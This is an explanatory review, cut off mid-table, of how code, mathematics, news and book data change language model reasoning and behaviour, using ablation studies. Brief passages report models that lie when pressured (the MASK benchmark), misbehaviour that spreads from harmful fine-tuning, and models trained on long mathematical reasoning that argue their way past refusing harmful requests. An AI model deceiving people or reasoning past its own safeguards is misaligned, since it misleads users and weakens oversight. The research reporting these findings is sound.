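# How much one kind of training data changes a language model's behavior on unrelated tasks

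## What a data domain is and how its effect is measured

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Developers split documents into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and train the network on the single task of assigning a probability to every possible next token, given the tokens so far. After each batch of text, the training procedure adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the tokens that actually came next. The task does not explicitly include reasoning, honesty or values, so whatever a model acquires of them at this stage comes from regularities in the documents. The choice of documents may therefore affect the model's behavior on subjects well beyond those the documents cover.

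Language models are trained in stages. Olmo 3, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, is a useful example because its developers released the training data along with the models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, mostly ordinary documents, followed by midtraining on 100 billion tokens with far more code, mathematics and question-and-answer text, and then a short stage on long documents. Post-training turns the resulting document predictor into an assistant. The Olmo team first fine-tuned the model on example answers, then trained it on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally used reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that pass a check. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts Olmo 3's post-training at 45 billion tokens, less than 1 percent of the pretraining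 total. Midtraining is the most loosely defined stage. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that developers have no agreed meaning for the word, and defines it as any phase between pretraining and post-training.

### Domains and their borders

A domain is a part of the training data defined by its source, subject or form. The data mixture is the share of training tokens that comes from each domain. Olmo 3's pretraining mixture is 76.1 percent web pages, 13.6 percent academic PDFs, 6.9 percent code from GitHub, 2.6 percent mathematical web pages, and 0.04 percent Wikipedia and Wikibooks. These shares depend more on the Olmo 3 team's decisions than on how much text was available. For example, code made up about 1.5 percent of the text the team collected, and the team repeated it roughly three times to reach its final share. In midtraining, code and synthetic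 mathematics each make up about a fifth of the mixture.

The oldest way to divide a corpus is by source, but this is of little use when almost all of the corpus comes from one web crawl. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) therefore sorts web pages by both topic and format, using 24 topics and 24 formats, such as tutorial or academic writing. Knowing a page's topic is almost no help in predicting its format. Reweighting the topics raised a one-billion-parameter model's average score on nine benchmarks from 51.6 to 53.7, reweighting the formats raised it to 53.4, and doing both raised it to 54.6. A study that divides its data only by topic will miss the effect of format.

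The effect an experiment measures depends on how researchers draw the boundaries between domains. A web page that explains how a program works can be classified as code, because it contains code, or as text, because most of it is prose. If researchers classify it as text and then remove "code", the page stays in the corpus and the experiment doesn't measure its effect. *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhao, Fang and colleagues, 2026) puts such pages in a separate category. Differences in where researchers draw this boundary explain part of the dispute over how code affects reasoning.

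### The counterfactual question

Claiming that a domain changed a model's behavior means comparing the model with a version trained without the domain, with less of it, or with it placed later in training. That version usually does not exist, so researchers train it in an ablation. It is hard to decide what else to hold constant when some of the data is removed.

Take a model with 80 billion tokens of ordinary text and 20 billion tokens of code in its training data. One possible comparison is a model with 100 billion tokens of text. The total stays constant, so this is a fixed-budget comparison. Another is a model with only the 80 billion tokens of text. Here the text stays constant and the code comes on top, which makes the comparison additive. Suppose the three models score as follows (the numbers are invented):

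| Training data | Knowledge quiz | Logic puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| 80 billion text + 20 billion code | 38 | 32 |
| 100 billion text | 40 | 33 |
| 80 billion text | 38 | 30 |

The quiz score falls by 2 points in the fixed-budget comparison but does not change in the additive one, so the loss comes from removing 20 billion tokens of text to make room for the code, not from the code itself. On the logic puzzles, adding code raises the score by 2 points in the additive comparison, but adding the same amount of text would have raised it by 3, so the gain may have nothing to do with code in particular.

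The two comparisons are related by simple arithmetic. Write S(t, c) for the score after t billion tokens of text and c billion of code. Then

$$S(80,20)-S(100,0)=[S(80,20)-S(80,0)]-[S(100,0)-S(80,0)].$$

The fixed-budget effect on the left equals what the code added minus what an equal amount of text would have added. This difference is the relevant measure for a developer with a limited budget. Someone who wants to know what a model learns from code needs the first bracket, which measures what the code added, and the second bracket to interpret it.

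Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024), in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*, ran all the comparisons this requires. In their fixed-budget series, every model trained on 132 billion tokens, with the share of code ranging from zero to 90 percent across models. In their additive series, they kept the text at 132 billion tokens and added code until it made up half of a 264-billion-token total. For comparison, they trained text-only models on the same total numbers of tokens. They also point out that at 90 percent code, the fixed-budget design leaves only about 13 billion tokens of text, so a model may fail a question because it barely handles English.

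A fixed-budget result also depends on what data replaces the removed domain. When Zhao and colleagues removed code, they scaled up all the remaining domains in proportion, including mathematics. A better mathematics score without code could therefore come from the missing code or from the additional mathematics, and they describe the trade-off partly in those terms.

Some studies use both designs. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether training on text about AI systems changes how a model behaves when it acts as one. For one model, they removed such text and replaced it with text from the remaining documents, a fixed-budget change. For others, they added about 5 billion tokens of synthetic documents to 500 billion tokens of pretraining text. This change is additive, but a 1 percent increase is probably too small for volume alone to explain much. They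 also varied placement, inserting the same 500 million synthetic tokens either throughout midtraining or only in a brief final stage.

### Percentages, points and chance

A score that rises from 10 to 12 is up 2 points in absolute terms and 20 percent in relative terms. When scores are low, a small absolute change can look dramatic in relative terms. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, one model scored 13.60 on Minerva-Math, a set of difficult mathematics problems, without code in its training data and 9.93 with it. That is a fall of 3.67 points, or 27 percent, though the same difference is 37 percent when measured from the lower score. The published scores are consistent with a test of 272 problems, in which case the difference is ten problems.

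A difference of ten problems could be luck, because training involves chance. A random seed sets the network's starting parameters and the order of the documents, so two runs with identical data but different seeds produce slightly different models. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) compares repeating a run to measuring an object twice to find out how precise the ruler is. In that project, the variation between runs was about twice the error from having a limited number of test questions, which is the error papers usually report. Scores also vary within a single run. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) found a spread of 1.7 percentage points on a science-question benchmark among the last 30 saved copies of one-billion-parameter models.

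Some data effects are much larger than this noise. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) reports 72 runs that compared web text with an equal blend of web text and synthetic text. The blend raised scores by 4.71 to 5.23 points, while changing the seed moved them by less than half a point. Other effects are harder to distinguish from noise. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), one measure of how well a model retrieves text verbatim improved with two seeds and worsened with the third, so a single run could have shown either result.

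Repeating a training run takes a lot of compute, so most pretraining studies do little of it. Tice and colleagues trained each model in their main comparison once, using about 20,000 hours on a high-end graphics processor per model. Their error bars cover eight ways of presenting the test questions but not variation between training runs. Petty and colleagues used five random seeds for each mixture, but their models had only 374 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Even many seeds would not show whether a result carries over to another model. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on identical mathematics data moved two base models, Qwen3 and Gemma 3, in opposite directions on many tasks outside mathematics.

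### Three outcomes to keep apart

Reasoning is the easiest outcome to measure. A benchmark is a set of problems with known answers, in mathematics, logic or programming, and the score is the share the model gets right. A higher score may still come from familiarity with the answer format or better recall of facts rather than better reasoning.

Researchers need to distinguish truthfulness from honesty before measuring either. *Truthful AI* (2021) defines a truthful system as one that states only what is true, and an honest system as one that states only what it believes. A system can have either property without the other. For example, a model that has learned a popular myth and repeats it is honest but untruthful. A model can also learn the facts well and still misstate them when a task rewards it for doing so. This distinction matters for training data because an encyclopedia could make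 a model's answers more accurate without making the model less likely to deceive.

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, built a test that separates honesty from truthfulness. They pressured a model to assert something false, for instance by asking it to write a press statement for a client with something to hide. They then asked about the same fact neutrally, several times, and took a consistent answer as the model's belief. They counted a statement that contradicted this belief as a lie, but not an evasion. Across 27 models, those trained with more computation tended to have more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but to be less honest (−0.60). Developers who treated a truthfulness score as an honesty score would have missed the second trend. The method depends on finding a stable belief, and *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*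 (2025) points out that honesty has no working definition when researchers cannot tell what a model takes to be true. Studies of training data seldom include this kind of test, so researchers know much more about how data affects truthfulness than about how it affects honesty.

Tests of values and dispositions, such as a tendency to deceive or seek power, have no factual answer key. The simplest tests are scenarios with fixed choices. Tice and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, generate 4,174 scenarios from writings on AI safety, each with one aligned and one misaligned action, and counted how often the tested models picked the misaligned one. Guessing would produce a rate of 50 percent, so a rate near that may mean a model has no leaning. Free-form answers reveal more, but they have to be graded, usually by another model, and graders make mistakes. When Ren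 and colleagues checked their automated pipeline against labels assigned by hand, the two agreed on 86.4 percent of examples. Agentic tests, which give the model tools and a task and record what it does, come closest to deployment. Small research models often lack the skill for them, and Tice and colleagues stress that their own scenarios measure a propensity, not the ability to act on it. Each study uses its own test, so misalignment rates can't be compared across studies.

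### Near and far transfer

Transfer is a change in performance or behavior outside the domain that the training covered. Psychologists debated it long before language models existed. Schools once taught Latin partly because they believed it strengthened reasoning in general. In 1901, Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth proposed instead that practice carries over only to the extent that the old and new situations share elements. The hope that training on code improves a language model's general reasoning is similar to the earlier belief about Latin.

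When text about AI systems changes how a model acts as an AI system, the transfer is near, because the documents describe the same kind of choice the model faces in the test. If training on code changed a model's answers about ethics, the transfer would be far, because code and ethics share almost nothing on the surface. Evidence of near transfer lends little support to claims of far transfer. Transfer also weakens between less similar reasoning tasks. *Breaking Barriers* (2025) found that gains from reinforcement learning transferred between mathematics and code, which both have strict formal structure, but found little sign of transfer to less structured fields.

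Training data can be close to a test in subject but far from it in the kind of task it asks the model to do. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) measured how misbehavior spreads from narrow, harmful fine-tuning data. Much of the effect remained when the subject changed but the kind of task stayed the same. Changing the task weakened the effect more sharply in all three models tested. This distinction between subject and task resembles the one between topic and format in web pages.

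No single method covers all of this. Controlled training runs are the best way to find out whether a domain caused a change. Comparisons across many existing models show whether a pattern holds beyond one developer's training recipe, although models trained on different shares of code tend to differ in many other ways too. Attribution methods try to identify which training documents lie behind a particular answer. Influence functions, for example, estimate how an output would shift if one training example counted for more or less. Fine-tuning experiments show how much a small, narrow dataset can alter a finished model. Studies of a model's internal features examine what changed inside the network when its behavior changed.

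## Training runs with code or mathematics added or removed

Many developers believe that training on code improves a language model's reasoning even on subjects unrelated to programming. This belief predates any controlled test of it. As Petty and colleagues recount, Yao Fu and Tushar Khot compared two generations of OpenAI's GPT-3 models in 2022. They speculated that code was part of the reason the newer generation was better at complex reasoning and at working through a problem in steps. The idea is plausible because programmers have to break a task into steps, keep track of intermediate values and get every step right. Developers have since increased the share of code in their training data. *To Code, or Not to Code?* (Aryabumi, Su and colleagues, 2025) reports that code made up 4.5 percent of the training data for Meta's Llama 2 and 17 percent for Llama 3.

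Comparing existing models cannot settle whether the belief is true, because developers usually make the code version of a model by training the finished model further on code. The code version has therefore also had more training in total.

### Early experiments: adding code, and choosing how much

Ma, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *At Which Training Stage Does Code Data Help LLMs Reasoning?*, trained a model with 2.6 billion parameters on 100 gigabytes of text and 50 gigabytes of Python code, and compared it with PanGu, an existing model of the same size trained only on text. The code model scored higher on all four reasoning tests outside programming. The difference was 3.9 points on analogies (36.1 versus 32.2), 1.7 on questions from the Chinese bar exam, and 0.1 on school science. On a logic test, the code model scored 40.9 and PanGu 36.4, but these scores are consistent with a test of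 only 22 questions, in which case the difference is a single question. The code model scored lower on a reading comprehension task that required finding the answer in a passage (8.7 versus 15.3).

This comparison added code to the text data without including a text-only model trained on the same total amount of data. Petty and colleagues point out that the code model was trained on about 42 billion tokens and PanGu on about 26.5 billion, and that the two also differed in optimizer settings and in a detail of their architecture. More training could therefore explain gains of this size. Ma and colleagues also added code when they fine-tuned models to follow instructions. The results were mixed, with small losses on science and analogies, and the researchers concluded that code helps more in pretraining.

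Aryabumi and colleagues pretrained 64 models with 470 million or 2.8 billion parameters. In one series, they varied the share of code from zero to 100 percent while keeping the total at 200 billion tokens. Reasoning in ordinary language, averaged over benchmarks such as question answering and sentence completion, was best at 25 percent code, where it was 3.4 percent above the model without code. It did not drop much up to 75 percent code, but at 100 percent it was 18.3 percent below the model without code. World knowledge, measured with trivia-style questions, fell by 3.4 percent at 25 percent code, 31 percent at 75 percent and 86 percent at 100 percent. Comparisons across released models suggest a similar compromise, at 15 to 25 percent code. All of these changes are relative, and the 3.4 percent gain in reasoning is small enough that a different random seed might account for a good part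 of it.

The larger gains in the paper come from changing the order of the data. One model trained on equal parts code and text for the first half of its 400 billion tokens, and then on text with 10 percent code. It scored 8.2 percent higher on reasoning than a text-only model and about 4 percent higher on knowledge. A model that began with only code and then switched to the same text-heavy mixture gained 8.8 percent on reasoning but lost a good deal of knowledge. A model trained on equal parts throughout gained only 3.2 percent on reasoning. The model that began with code trained on only slightly more code in total than this one (55 percent against 50), so the amount of code cannot explain why it reasoned better, and ending on text seems to matter.

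Code also helped when it was included in a final training stage of 40 billion tokens of high-quality data. With 20 percent code in that stage, reasoning scores rose by 3.6 percent and knowledge scores by 10.1 percent. Without code, reasoning scores did not improve and knowledge scores rose by 3.1 percent. The larger knowledge gain with code is odd, because code contains few of the facts tested by trivia questions, and more code had lowered knowledge scores in the earlier series.

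### What improved and what got worse

Petty and colleagues avoided the problems in these comparisons by running both fixed-budget and additive series, with text-only controls. They also chose tests that show what kind of skill changes. In one test, COGS-vf, a model turns an English sentence into a formula. "A hedgehog ate the cake" becomes an expression with *eat* as the function and the hedgehog and the cake as its arguments. After fine-tuning on such pairs, the model must convert sentences that put familiar grammatical structures in new positions.

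Accuracy on these hard cases started at 16 to 19 percent and rose with the share of code. A fitted line rises by about 1.5 points for every 10 percentage points of code in the fixed-budget series, and slightly more in the additive one. The line for the text-only controls falls slightly, so additional text did not produce the same gain. This is some of the clearest evidence that models learn something from code that they don't learn from text. The researchers counted outputs with balanced parentheses to check whether the models had merely learned to write tidier formulas. In most comparisons, code left that count unchanged or slightly lower, and the models had instead become better at working out which word belonged in which slot.

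Accuracy on multiple-choice arithmetic also improved, especially with long numbers. For five-digit problems, the fitted line in the additive series rises by about 20 points as the share of code goes from zero to half. In the fixed-budget series, the gain was smaller, and accuracy peaked when code made up 40 to 50 percent of the data.

Performance fell on tasks that depend on ordinary language or on facts. In one, models had to turn active sentences into passive ones, which requires the same kind of generalization as COGS-vf but has English as its output. In the additive series, the fitted accuracy at half code was about 64 percent for the models with code and about 82 percent for the text-only controls. Accuracy on general knowledge questions, such as how many legs a horse has, started at around 24 percent and fell by about 5 points as code grew to half of the data. The amount of text stayed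 constant, so lost text cannot explain that fall. Code seems to have interfered with what the models learned from the text.

Petty and colleagues then tested the non-programming tasks in BigBench, a large and varied collection. They shuffled the code shares at random to see what chance would produce. In the multiple-choice tasks of the fixed-budget series, code spread the results out more than chance would (p = 0.0002) and raised scores on the tasks that benefited most (p = 0.006), but it did not significantly change the average. Whether a study finds that code helps therefore depends heavily on which tasks it includes. *The Magic Correlations* (2026) found the same within a single category, common sense. Across nine mixtures with 25, 35 or 45 percent code, a one-billion-parameter model's scores on two tests of physical common sense fell as code increased (correlations of −0.94 and −0.77),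 while its score on a test of social common sense tended to rise (0.51).

### Damaging code to see which parts matter

If code helps with some reasoning, the cause could be its logic, rigid layout, descriptive names or English comments. Waheed, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs*, tested these possibilities by damaging one property at a time. They assembled 120,000 programming instructions with answers in ten languages and 120,000 ordinary instructions, then fine-tuned models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on many altered versions. In some versions they removed all the spaces or replaced keywords such as *if* and *return* with nonsense words. In others they swapped the comments for unrelated ones, or had a language model rewrite the program as pseudocode, a flowchart or a list of steps in English. The project took 3,331 fine-tuning runs.

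Before altering anything, the researchers compared four versions of each model: one without fine-tuning, and three fine-tuned on ordinary instructions, code instructions, or an equal mix of both. A version trained on code, either alone or in the mix, scored best on 64 percent of language tasks and 86 percent of mathematics and code-understanding tasks. Because two of the four versions included code, chance alone would give 50 percent, so the evidence for language tasks is weak. The ordinary and code instructions also contain different questions from different sources, so some of the difference in scores may come from the quality of the answers.

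The damaged versions are more informative, because they all start from the same programs. Changes to layout and syntax generally did more harm than changes to names and comments, especially on mathematics and code. But pseudocode and flowcharts often worked as well as real code, or better, on tasks other than writing programs. Plain English steps usually did worse. Even code with absurd or misleading comments remained competitive. The benefit seems to come from a compact layout that shows the order of steps and the branches between them, and evidently does not require a program that runs or that a person could easily read.

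The models in these fine-tuning experiments had already seen a lot of code in pretraining, so fine-tuning may have drawn on skills they already had. *Not All Code Is Equal* (2026) compared small fine-tuning sets of 8,087 examples, grouped by the number of branches or lines in the programs. Training on code often led to better reasoning than training on ordinary language, though not for every model or benchmark, and programs of intermediate complexity helped most. These experiments don't cover the effects of insecure code on a model's behavior.

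### Removing pure code from a large corpus

Zhao and colleagues made the most direct challenge to the belief that training on code helps a model with unrelated tasks. They built a corpus of about 10 trillion tokens and divided it into seven domains: web pages, code, mixed code and language (Code-NL), mathematics, Wikipedia, books and multilingual text. They defined code very narrowly, as programs taken mainly from GitHub repositories, with comments and explanations removed. Notebooks, question-and-answer pages, Markdown and HTML went into Code-NL. When they removed code, they kept Code-NL and filled the gap with data from the other domains.

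The models were mixture-of-experts models, which contain many small subnetworks (experts) and a router that sends each token to a few of them. Training used only a fraction of the corpus. The published settings, for a version with 16 experts, list 24,000 steps of 2,048 sequences each. At a typical length of 4,096 to 8,192 tokens per sequence, that is 200 to 400 billion tokens, similar to the amount in the earlier studies.

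As expected, removing code hurt programming badly. Surprisingly, the model trained with code scored 14.38 percent lower on average across the mathematics benchmarks than the model trained without it. With code, scores on simple word problems hardly changed (GSM8K was 0.4 percent higher), but scores on harder benchmarks fell by 22.64 percent on MATH, 47.16 percent on OlympiadBench and 71.53 percent on Minerva-Math. Scores on two tests of everyday common sense fell by a little over 2 percent.

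These percentages must be relative. The paper gives actual scores for four smaller models, and none of them reaches 20 percent on OlympiadBench or Minerva-Math, so a fall of 47 or 71 percentage points would be impossible. Two of the four are mixture-of-experts models and two are dense, meaning that they have no separate experts. The table shows each score with code and then without it. The last column is recalculated from all the mathematics scores listed for each model.

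| Model | MATH500 | OlympiadBench | GSM8K | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 experts | 26.4 / 33.6 | 10.2 / 9.3 | 54.6 / 56.5 | 33.8 / 35.9 |
| 16 experts | 24.0 / 27.0 | 14.2 / 10.8 | 46.4 / 49.7 | 30.4 / 31.3 |
| Dense, 5 billion parameters | 38.0 / 45.4 | 15.6 / 12.9 | 64.6 / 63.1 | 42.5 / 43.9 |
| Dense, 1 billion parameters | 22.8 / 25.6 | 4.2 / 0.6 | 27.0 / 29.6 | 24.1 / 25.4 |

The result for MATH500, a 500-problem selection from MATH, appears in all four models, which score 3 to 7 points higher without code. On OlympiadBench all four score higher with code, although that benchmark gave one of the largest percentage changes for the main model. On average the models lose one or two points with code, a relative loss of 3 to 6 percent, well short of 14.38 percent. The smaller models only partly confirm the main results, though Zhao and colleagues describe them as confirmation. A cautious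 summary is that pure code did not improve mathematics overall and probably lowered scores on one demanding benchmark by a few points.

The matching experiment removed mathematics instead, which lowered the 5-billion-parameter model's score on MATH500 from 38.0 to 11.6. In the main model, including mathematics raised the score on CodeForces, which consists of competitive programming problems, by 37.11 percent, but lowered the score on CruxEval, which tests whether a model can predict a program's output, by 17.30 percent. The absolute scores of the four smaller models support neither result well. None of them solved even 6 percent of the CodeForces problems, and including mathematics improved one model's score (from 3.9 to 5.6), left two unchanged and lowered one. On CruxEval, all four scored 1 to 5 points higher with mathematics, the opposite of the main model's result.

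#### Mathematics that is laid out like code

Zhao and colleagues then asked whether they could get the benefits of code's structure without the code. They trained a simple text classifier to tell programs from ordinary web text and ran it over their mathematics corpus. It picked out mathematical documents that look like code, with numbered steps, indented cases and checks of intermediate results. They replaced part of the ordinary mathematics with these documents, which they call cognitive scaffolds, and kept the total amount of mathematics the same.

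Average performance on mathematics rose by 17.56 percent, again in relative terms. MATH improved by 23.17 percent and OlympiadBench by 47.78 percent, while GSM8K fell by 6.29 percent. Programming changed by only about 1 percent. The result fits the finding of Waheed and colleagues that pseudocode can stand in for code, but it does not prove that layout is the cause. The selected documents have an average length of 2,821, against 531 for the original mathematics data, and contain more steps per solution. Longer and more thorough solutions might help regardless of layout. Comparing them with equally long solutions in ordinary prose would separate the two explanations.

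The researchers also examined how the router distributed tokens among the main model's 64 experts. Removing code changed which experts handled programming problems and, to some extent, which handled mathematics. Removing the scaffolds caused smaller and more scattered changes. They took this as a sign that scaffolds improve reasoning without forcing the network to reorganize. The evidence for that is thin because experts have no fixed roles before training, so two models trained separately on identical data may also divide the work differently. The changes would be more informative if compared with that ordinary variation. A change in routing also does not show that it caused a change in scores.

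### Why the studies disagree

The researchers differed most obviously in what they counted as code. Aryabumi and colleagues included some markup, such as HTML and Markdown, in the code they used to start their models, and Petty and colleagues left comments in place. Much of the material they removed or added was therefore explanation in English. Zhao and colleagues argue that such mixed documents, rather than programs themselves, produced the gains in earlier work. Attribution studies do find code among the documents that influence reasoning, but their results also depend on what counts as code.

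Their own experiment cannot confirm this explanation, because it tested only the removal of pure code and kept the mixed documents, Code-NL, in both models' training data. Aryabumi and colleagues have some relevant evidence. When they replaced 15 percent of a code-only corpus with GitHub issues, notebooks and programming forums, reasoning in ordinary language improved by 6.3 percent. But a model trained only on code has seen little English, so almost any English might have helped it. Replacing 10 percent of the same corpus with high-quality synthetic Python problems improved reasoning even more, by 9 percent.

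The studies also differed in what replaced the code. Aryabumi and colleagues used text, as did Petty and colleagues, while Zhao and colleagues used both text and more mathematics. If code had been a fifth of the mixture, for example, removing it would have increased the amount of mathematics by 25 percent, which could raise a MATH score by itself.

The studies also use different benchmarks. *To Code, or Not to Code?* reports improved "reasoning," measured mostly by tests of reading, common sense and inference between sentences. Zhao and colleagues found a decline in competition mathematics, while Petty and colleagues found gains in arithmetic, which takes careful calculation but little insight. Models too small to solve any olympiad problems can still show an effect on multiplication, so model size limits which effects a study can detect. All the models in these pretraining studies are much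 smaller than those companies now deploy.

Each explanation can be tested. If programs themselves teach general reasoning, code without comments should improve performance on tasks unrelated to code more than an equal amount of good text does. The MATH500 results are already evidence against this, though the gains on COGS-vf support a narrower version, in which code helps with tasks that have a formal output. If the mixed documents are responsible, as Zhao and colleagues propose, removing them and keeping pure code should make reasoning worse. If code hurts mathematics only by replacing mathematical data, adding code while keeping the amount of mathematics constant should do no harm. A drop in mathematics performance would suggest that code interferes with it, as Petty and colleagues saw with general knowledge.

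The studies agree more than their titles suggest. With a fixed training budget, including a large share of code reduces a model's factual knowledge. Code improves some tasks with a formal structure, but there is little evidence that it improves reasoning in general. Training on structured tasks also helps with code only in some cases. *Conditional Transfer from Controlled Pretraining Mixtures to Code* (2026) varied 30 percent of a pretraining mixture and found that training on a task had a detectable effect on that same task in only 14 of 27 cases. The kinds of task that models learned most easily were not the ones that helped most with programming.

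### Mathematics in post-training

Mathematics is especially useful in post-training because a program can check whether an answer is right. Developers can fine-tune a model on worked solutions, usually written by a stronger model (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT), or reward it when its own answers are correct (reinforcement learning, or RL). Both methods raise mathematics scores, and developers hope the improvement carries over to other tasks.

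Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested this hope on more than 20 published reasoning models. They measured transfer by dividing a model's average relative gain on other tasks by its average relative gain on mathematics:

$$\text{transferability index} = 100 \times \frac{\text{average relative gain on other tasks}}{\text{average relative gain on mathematics}}$$

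A negative value means the model improved at mathematics but got worse at other tasks. Published models trained with rewards consistently scored higher on this index than those trained on solutions, many of which had become worse at tasks that need little reasoning. Because these models differ in many ways, the researchers also trained their own from one base model, Qwen3-14B, using the same mathematics problems for both methods.

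| Benchmark | Base model | Worked solutions | Rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| HaluEval (spotting invented facts) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

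The model improved or held steady on every test here when trained with rewards, while training on worked solutions improved its science and planning scores but lowered its scores on programming and following instructions. Some of these numbers probably reflect the form of the answers more than ability. HaluEval asks yes-or-no questions, so a model that guessed would score about 50, and a score of 2.3 suggests that the model had stopped answering in the expected form. The rise in the planning score from 10.7 to 68.6 may overstate the gain in ability, since a base model that scores so low may not have known how to present its answer. That rise is a relative gain of more than 500 percent, so this one benchmark dominates the transferability index.

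Huan and colleagues suggest that training on worked solutions changes the network more than training with rewards does, and so disturbs skills it already had. They measured how far the model's internal activity moved during training. On tasks that need little reasoning, the average shift was 36.9 with rewards and 38.2 with worked solutions. The two models differ far more in performance than in this measurement, so the overall size of the shift can hardly explain the performance gap.

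#### Longer training and better solutions

Later experiments show that training on worked mathematics solutions can improve performance on other tasks if it runs long enough, so a short run can miss the effect. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) used the same base model as Huan and colleagues, Qwen3-14B, and about 20,000 long solutions from a similar source. After one pass through the data, they saw the same weak transfer. When they continued to eight passes, performance outside mathematics dipped at first, while the model's answers grew very long, then recovered and surpassed the base model's. By the end, scores had risen from 37.5 to 55.1 on LiveCodeBench, from 44.1 to 63.3 on GPQA and from 64.2 to 68.9 on IFEval.

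Repetition helped more than variety. With the number of training steps fixed, eight passes over 2,500 solutions raised the GPQA score to 59.9, while one pass over 20,000 solutions raised it only to 46.8. The stronger base model also gained more from the same data. The larger model gained nearly 18 points on LiveCodeBench, while the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 gained just 2. Training on a lower-quality dataset reduced the larger model's LiveCodeBench score to 20.4.

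Training on long solutions to Countdown, a game in which players combine a few given numbers to reach a target, raised the larger model's scores on mathematics, science and programming. The scores rose more than they did after training on real mathematics problems whose solutions gave only a final summary, without the reasoning. Countdown covers almost no mathematical content, so the model must have learned something from the steps in the solutions, which include trying an approach, noticing that it fails, going back and checking the result.

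Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, found another reason why earlier comparisons had favored reward training over supervised fine-tuning. A reward-trained model learns from several attempts at each problem, but researchers had usually given the fine-tuned model only one solution per problem. Hou and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics both ways. Reward training raised its average on twelve other benchmarks from 33.8 to 43.8, and fine-tuning on one solution per problem did worse. Fine-tuning on as many correct solutions as the reward-trained model had produced, about 39,000, nearly closed the gap, and using all 138,000 attempts, including the wrong ones, eliminated it. The larger sets contained more of the rare solution methods, which the researchers think is why they helped.

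The best result, better than reward training, came from a set in which 90 percent of the solutions were from the reward-trained model itself and 10 percent were from a stronger one. This qualifies the finding, because most of the data can't be produced without doing the reward training first. The averages also include some formatting failures. On MMLU-Pro, which has up to ten options per question, a model trained on a single solution per problem from the stronger model scored 1.1 percent, far worse than guessing.

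#### Where transfer runs out

Reward training on one domain also does little for some others. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found that scores in mathematics, code and science rise when a model trains on other domains, but that scores on logic puzzles, simulation and questions about tables improve little unless the model trains on those tasks directly. Easy benchmarks gained more than hard ones. Mathematics, code and science probably benefit more because they are common in pretraining data, and rewards bring out what the model has already learned. In *When Domains Interact* (2026), training on logic problems brought a model to about 97 percent on a logic test, while training on mathematics or science mostly left it near 30 percent.

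In *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025), reward training on mathematics improved puzzle solving but often lowered scores in programming, a related skill, whereas Huan and colleagues measured a large gain. In the same experiments, training on code helped a model that already followed instructions on most other tasks, but it led a base model to answer other questions in a code-like format that the grading program often could not read. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) found that reward training on mathematics preserves a model's other skills better than training on worked solutions does, but improves them little.

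Most of these experiments measure only whether a model gets answers right. Ren, Wang and colleagues also tested whether their models still refused harmful requests, and found that they refused less often after training on long mathematical solutions. The models' reasoning would include justifications for helping, for instance that a request was for educational purposes. The decline was much smaller when the researchers trained on the same mathematics without the long reasoning, so the mathematical content cannot account for the difference. The models seem to have applied a habit that is useful for solving equations, searching for a way past every obstacle, to their own refusals.

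## Training runs with news, books or dialogue

Researchers have tested news, books and dialogue much less thoroughly than code. Most of the direct evidence on books comes from one Norwegian-language project, and some of the work on dialogue uses tiny models trained on less text than a child hears. Petty and colleagues raised code's share of the training data step by step while keeping the total amount constant, but none of the main experiments on news, books or dialogue did this. Still, news and conversation are full of opinions, so they are better suited than code to showing whether training data changes a model's values.

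### Newspapers and books in Norwegian

In late 2023, organizations representing Norwegian publishers wrote to their government to demand compensation for the use of their material in training language models. The Ministry of Culture and Equality asked the National Library of Norway to measure how valuable the material was for training them. The library, which has digitized almost every book in Norwegian and about 85 percent of the newspapers ever published in the country, did the study with the University of Oslo and the Norwegian University of Science and Technology. *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2024) reports the results.

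The researchers first trained a 7-billion-parameter base model from scratch on 40 billion words from web pages, Wikipedia, code, government documents, and public-domain books and newspapers. They then continued training nine copies of it, each on a different selection of copyrighted text, for 10,000 steps, or about 40 billion tokens. They tested every model on 28 Norwegian tasks, grouped the results into nine skills, and added up the nine scores. The table shows four of the nine selections.

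| Skill | Base | Newspapers | Nonfiction books | Fiction books | Nonfiction and newspapers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norwegian language | 38.3 | 58.2 | 52.5 | 41.2 | 54.5 |
| Translation | 41.6 | 52.9 | 38.9 | 37.3 | 40.5 |
| Sentiment analysis | 69.5 | 76.6 | 76.3 | 74.2 | 79.0 |
| Fairness and truthfulness | 53.5 | 48.0 | 56.5 | 48.0 | 53.9 |
| Reading comprehension | 38.0 | 35.3 | 31.8 | 33.7 | 36.7 |
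| World knowledge | 41.1 | 41.6 | 41.1 | 39.7 | 41.9 |
| Common sense | 39.9 | 37.8 | 40.7 | 41.4 | 42.7 |
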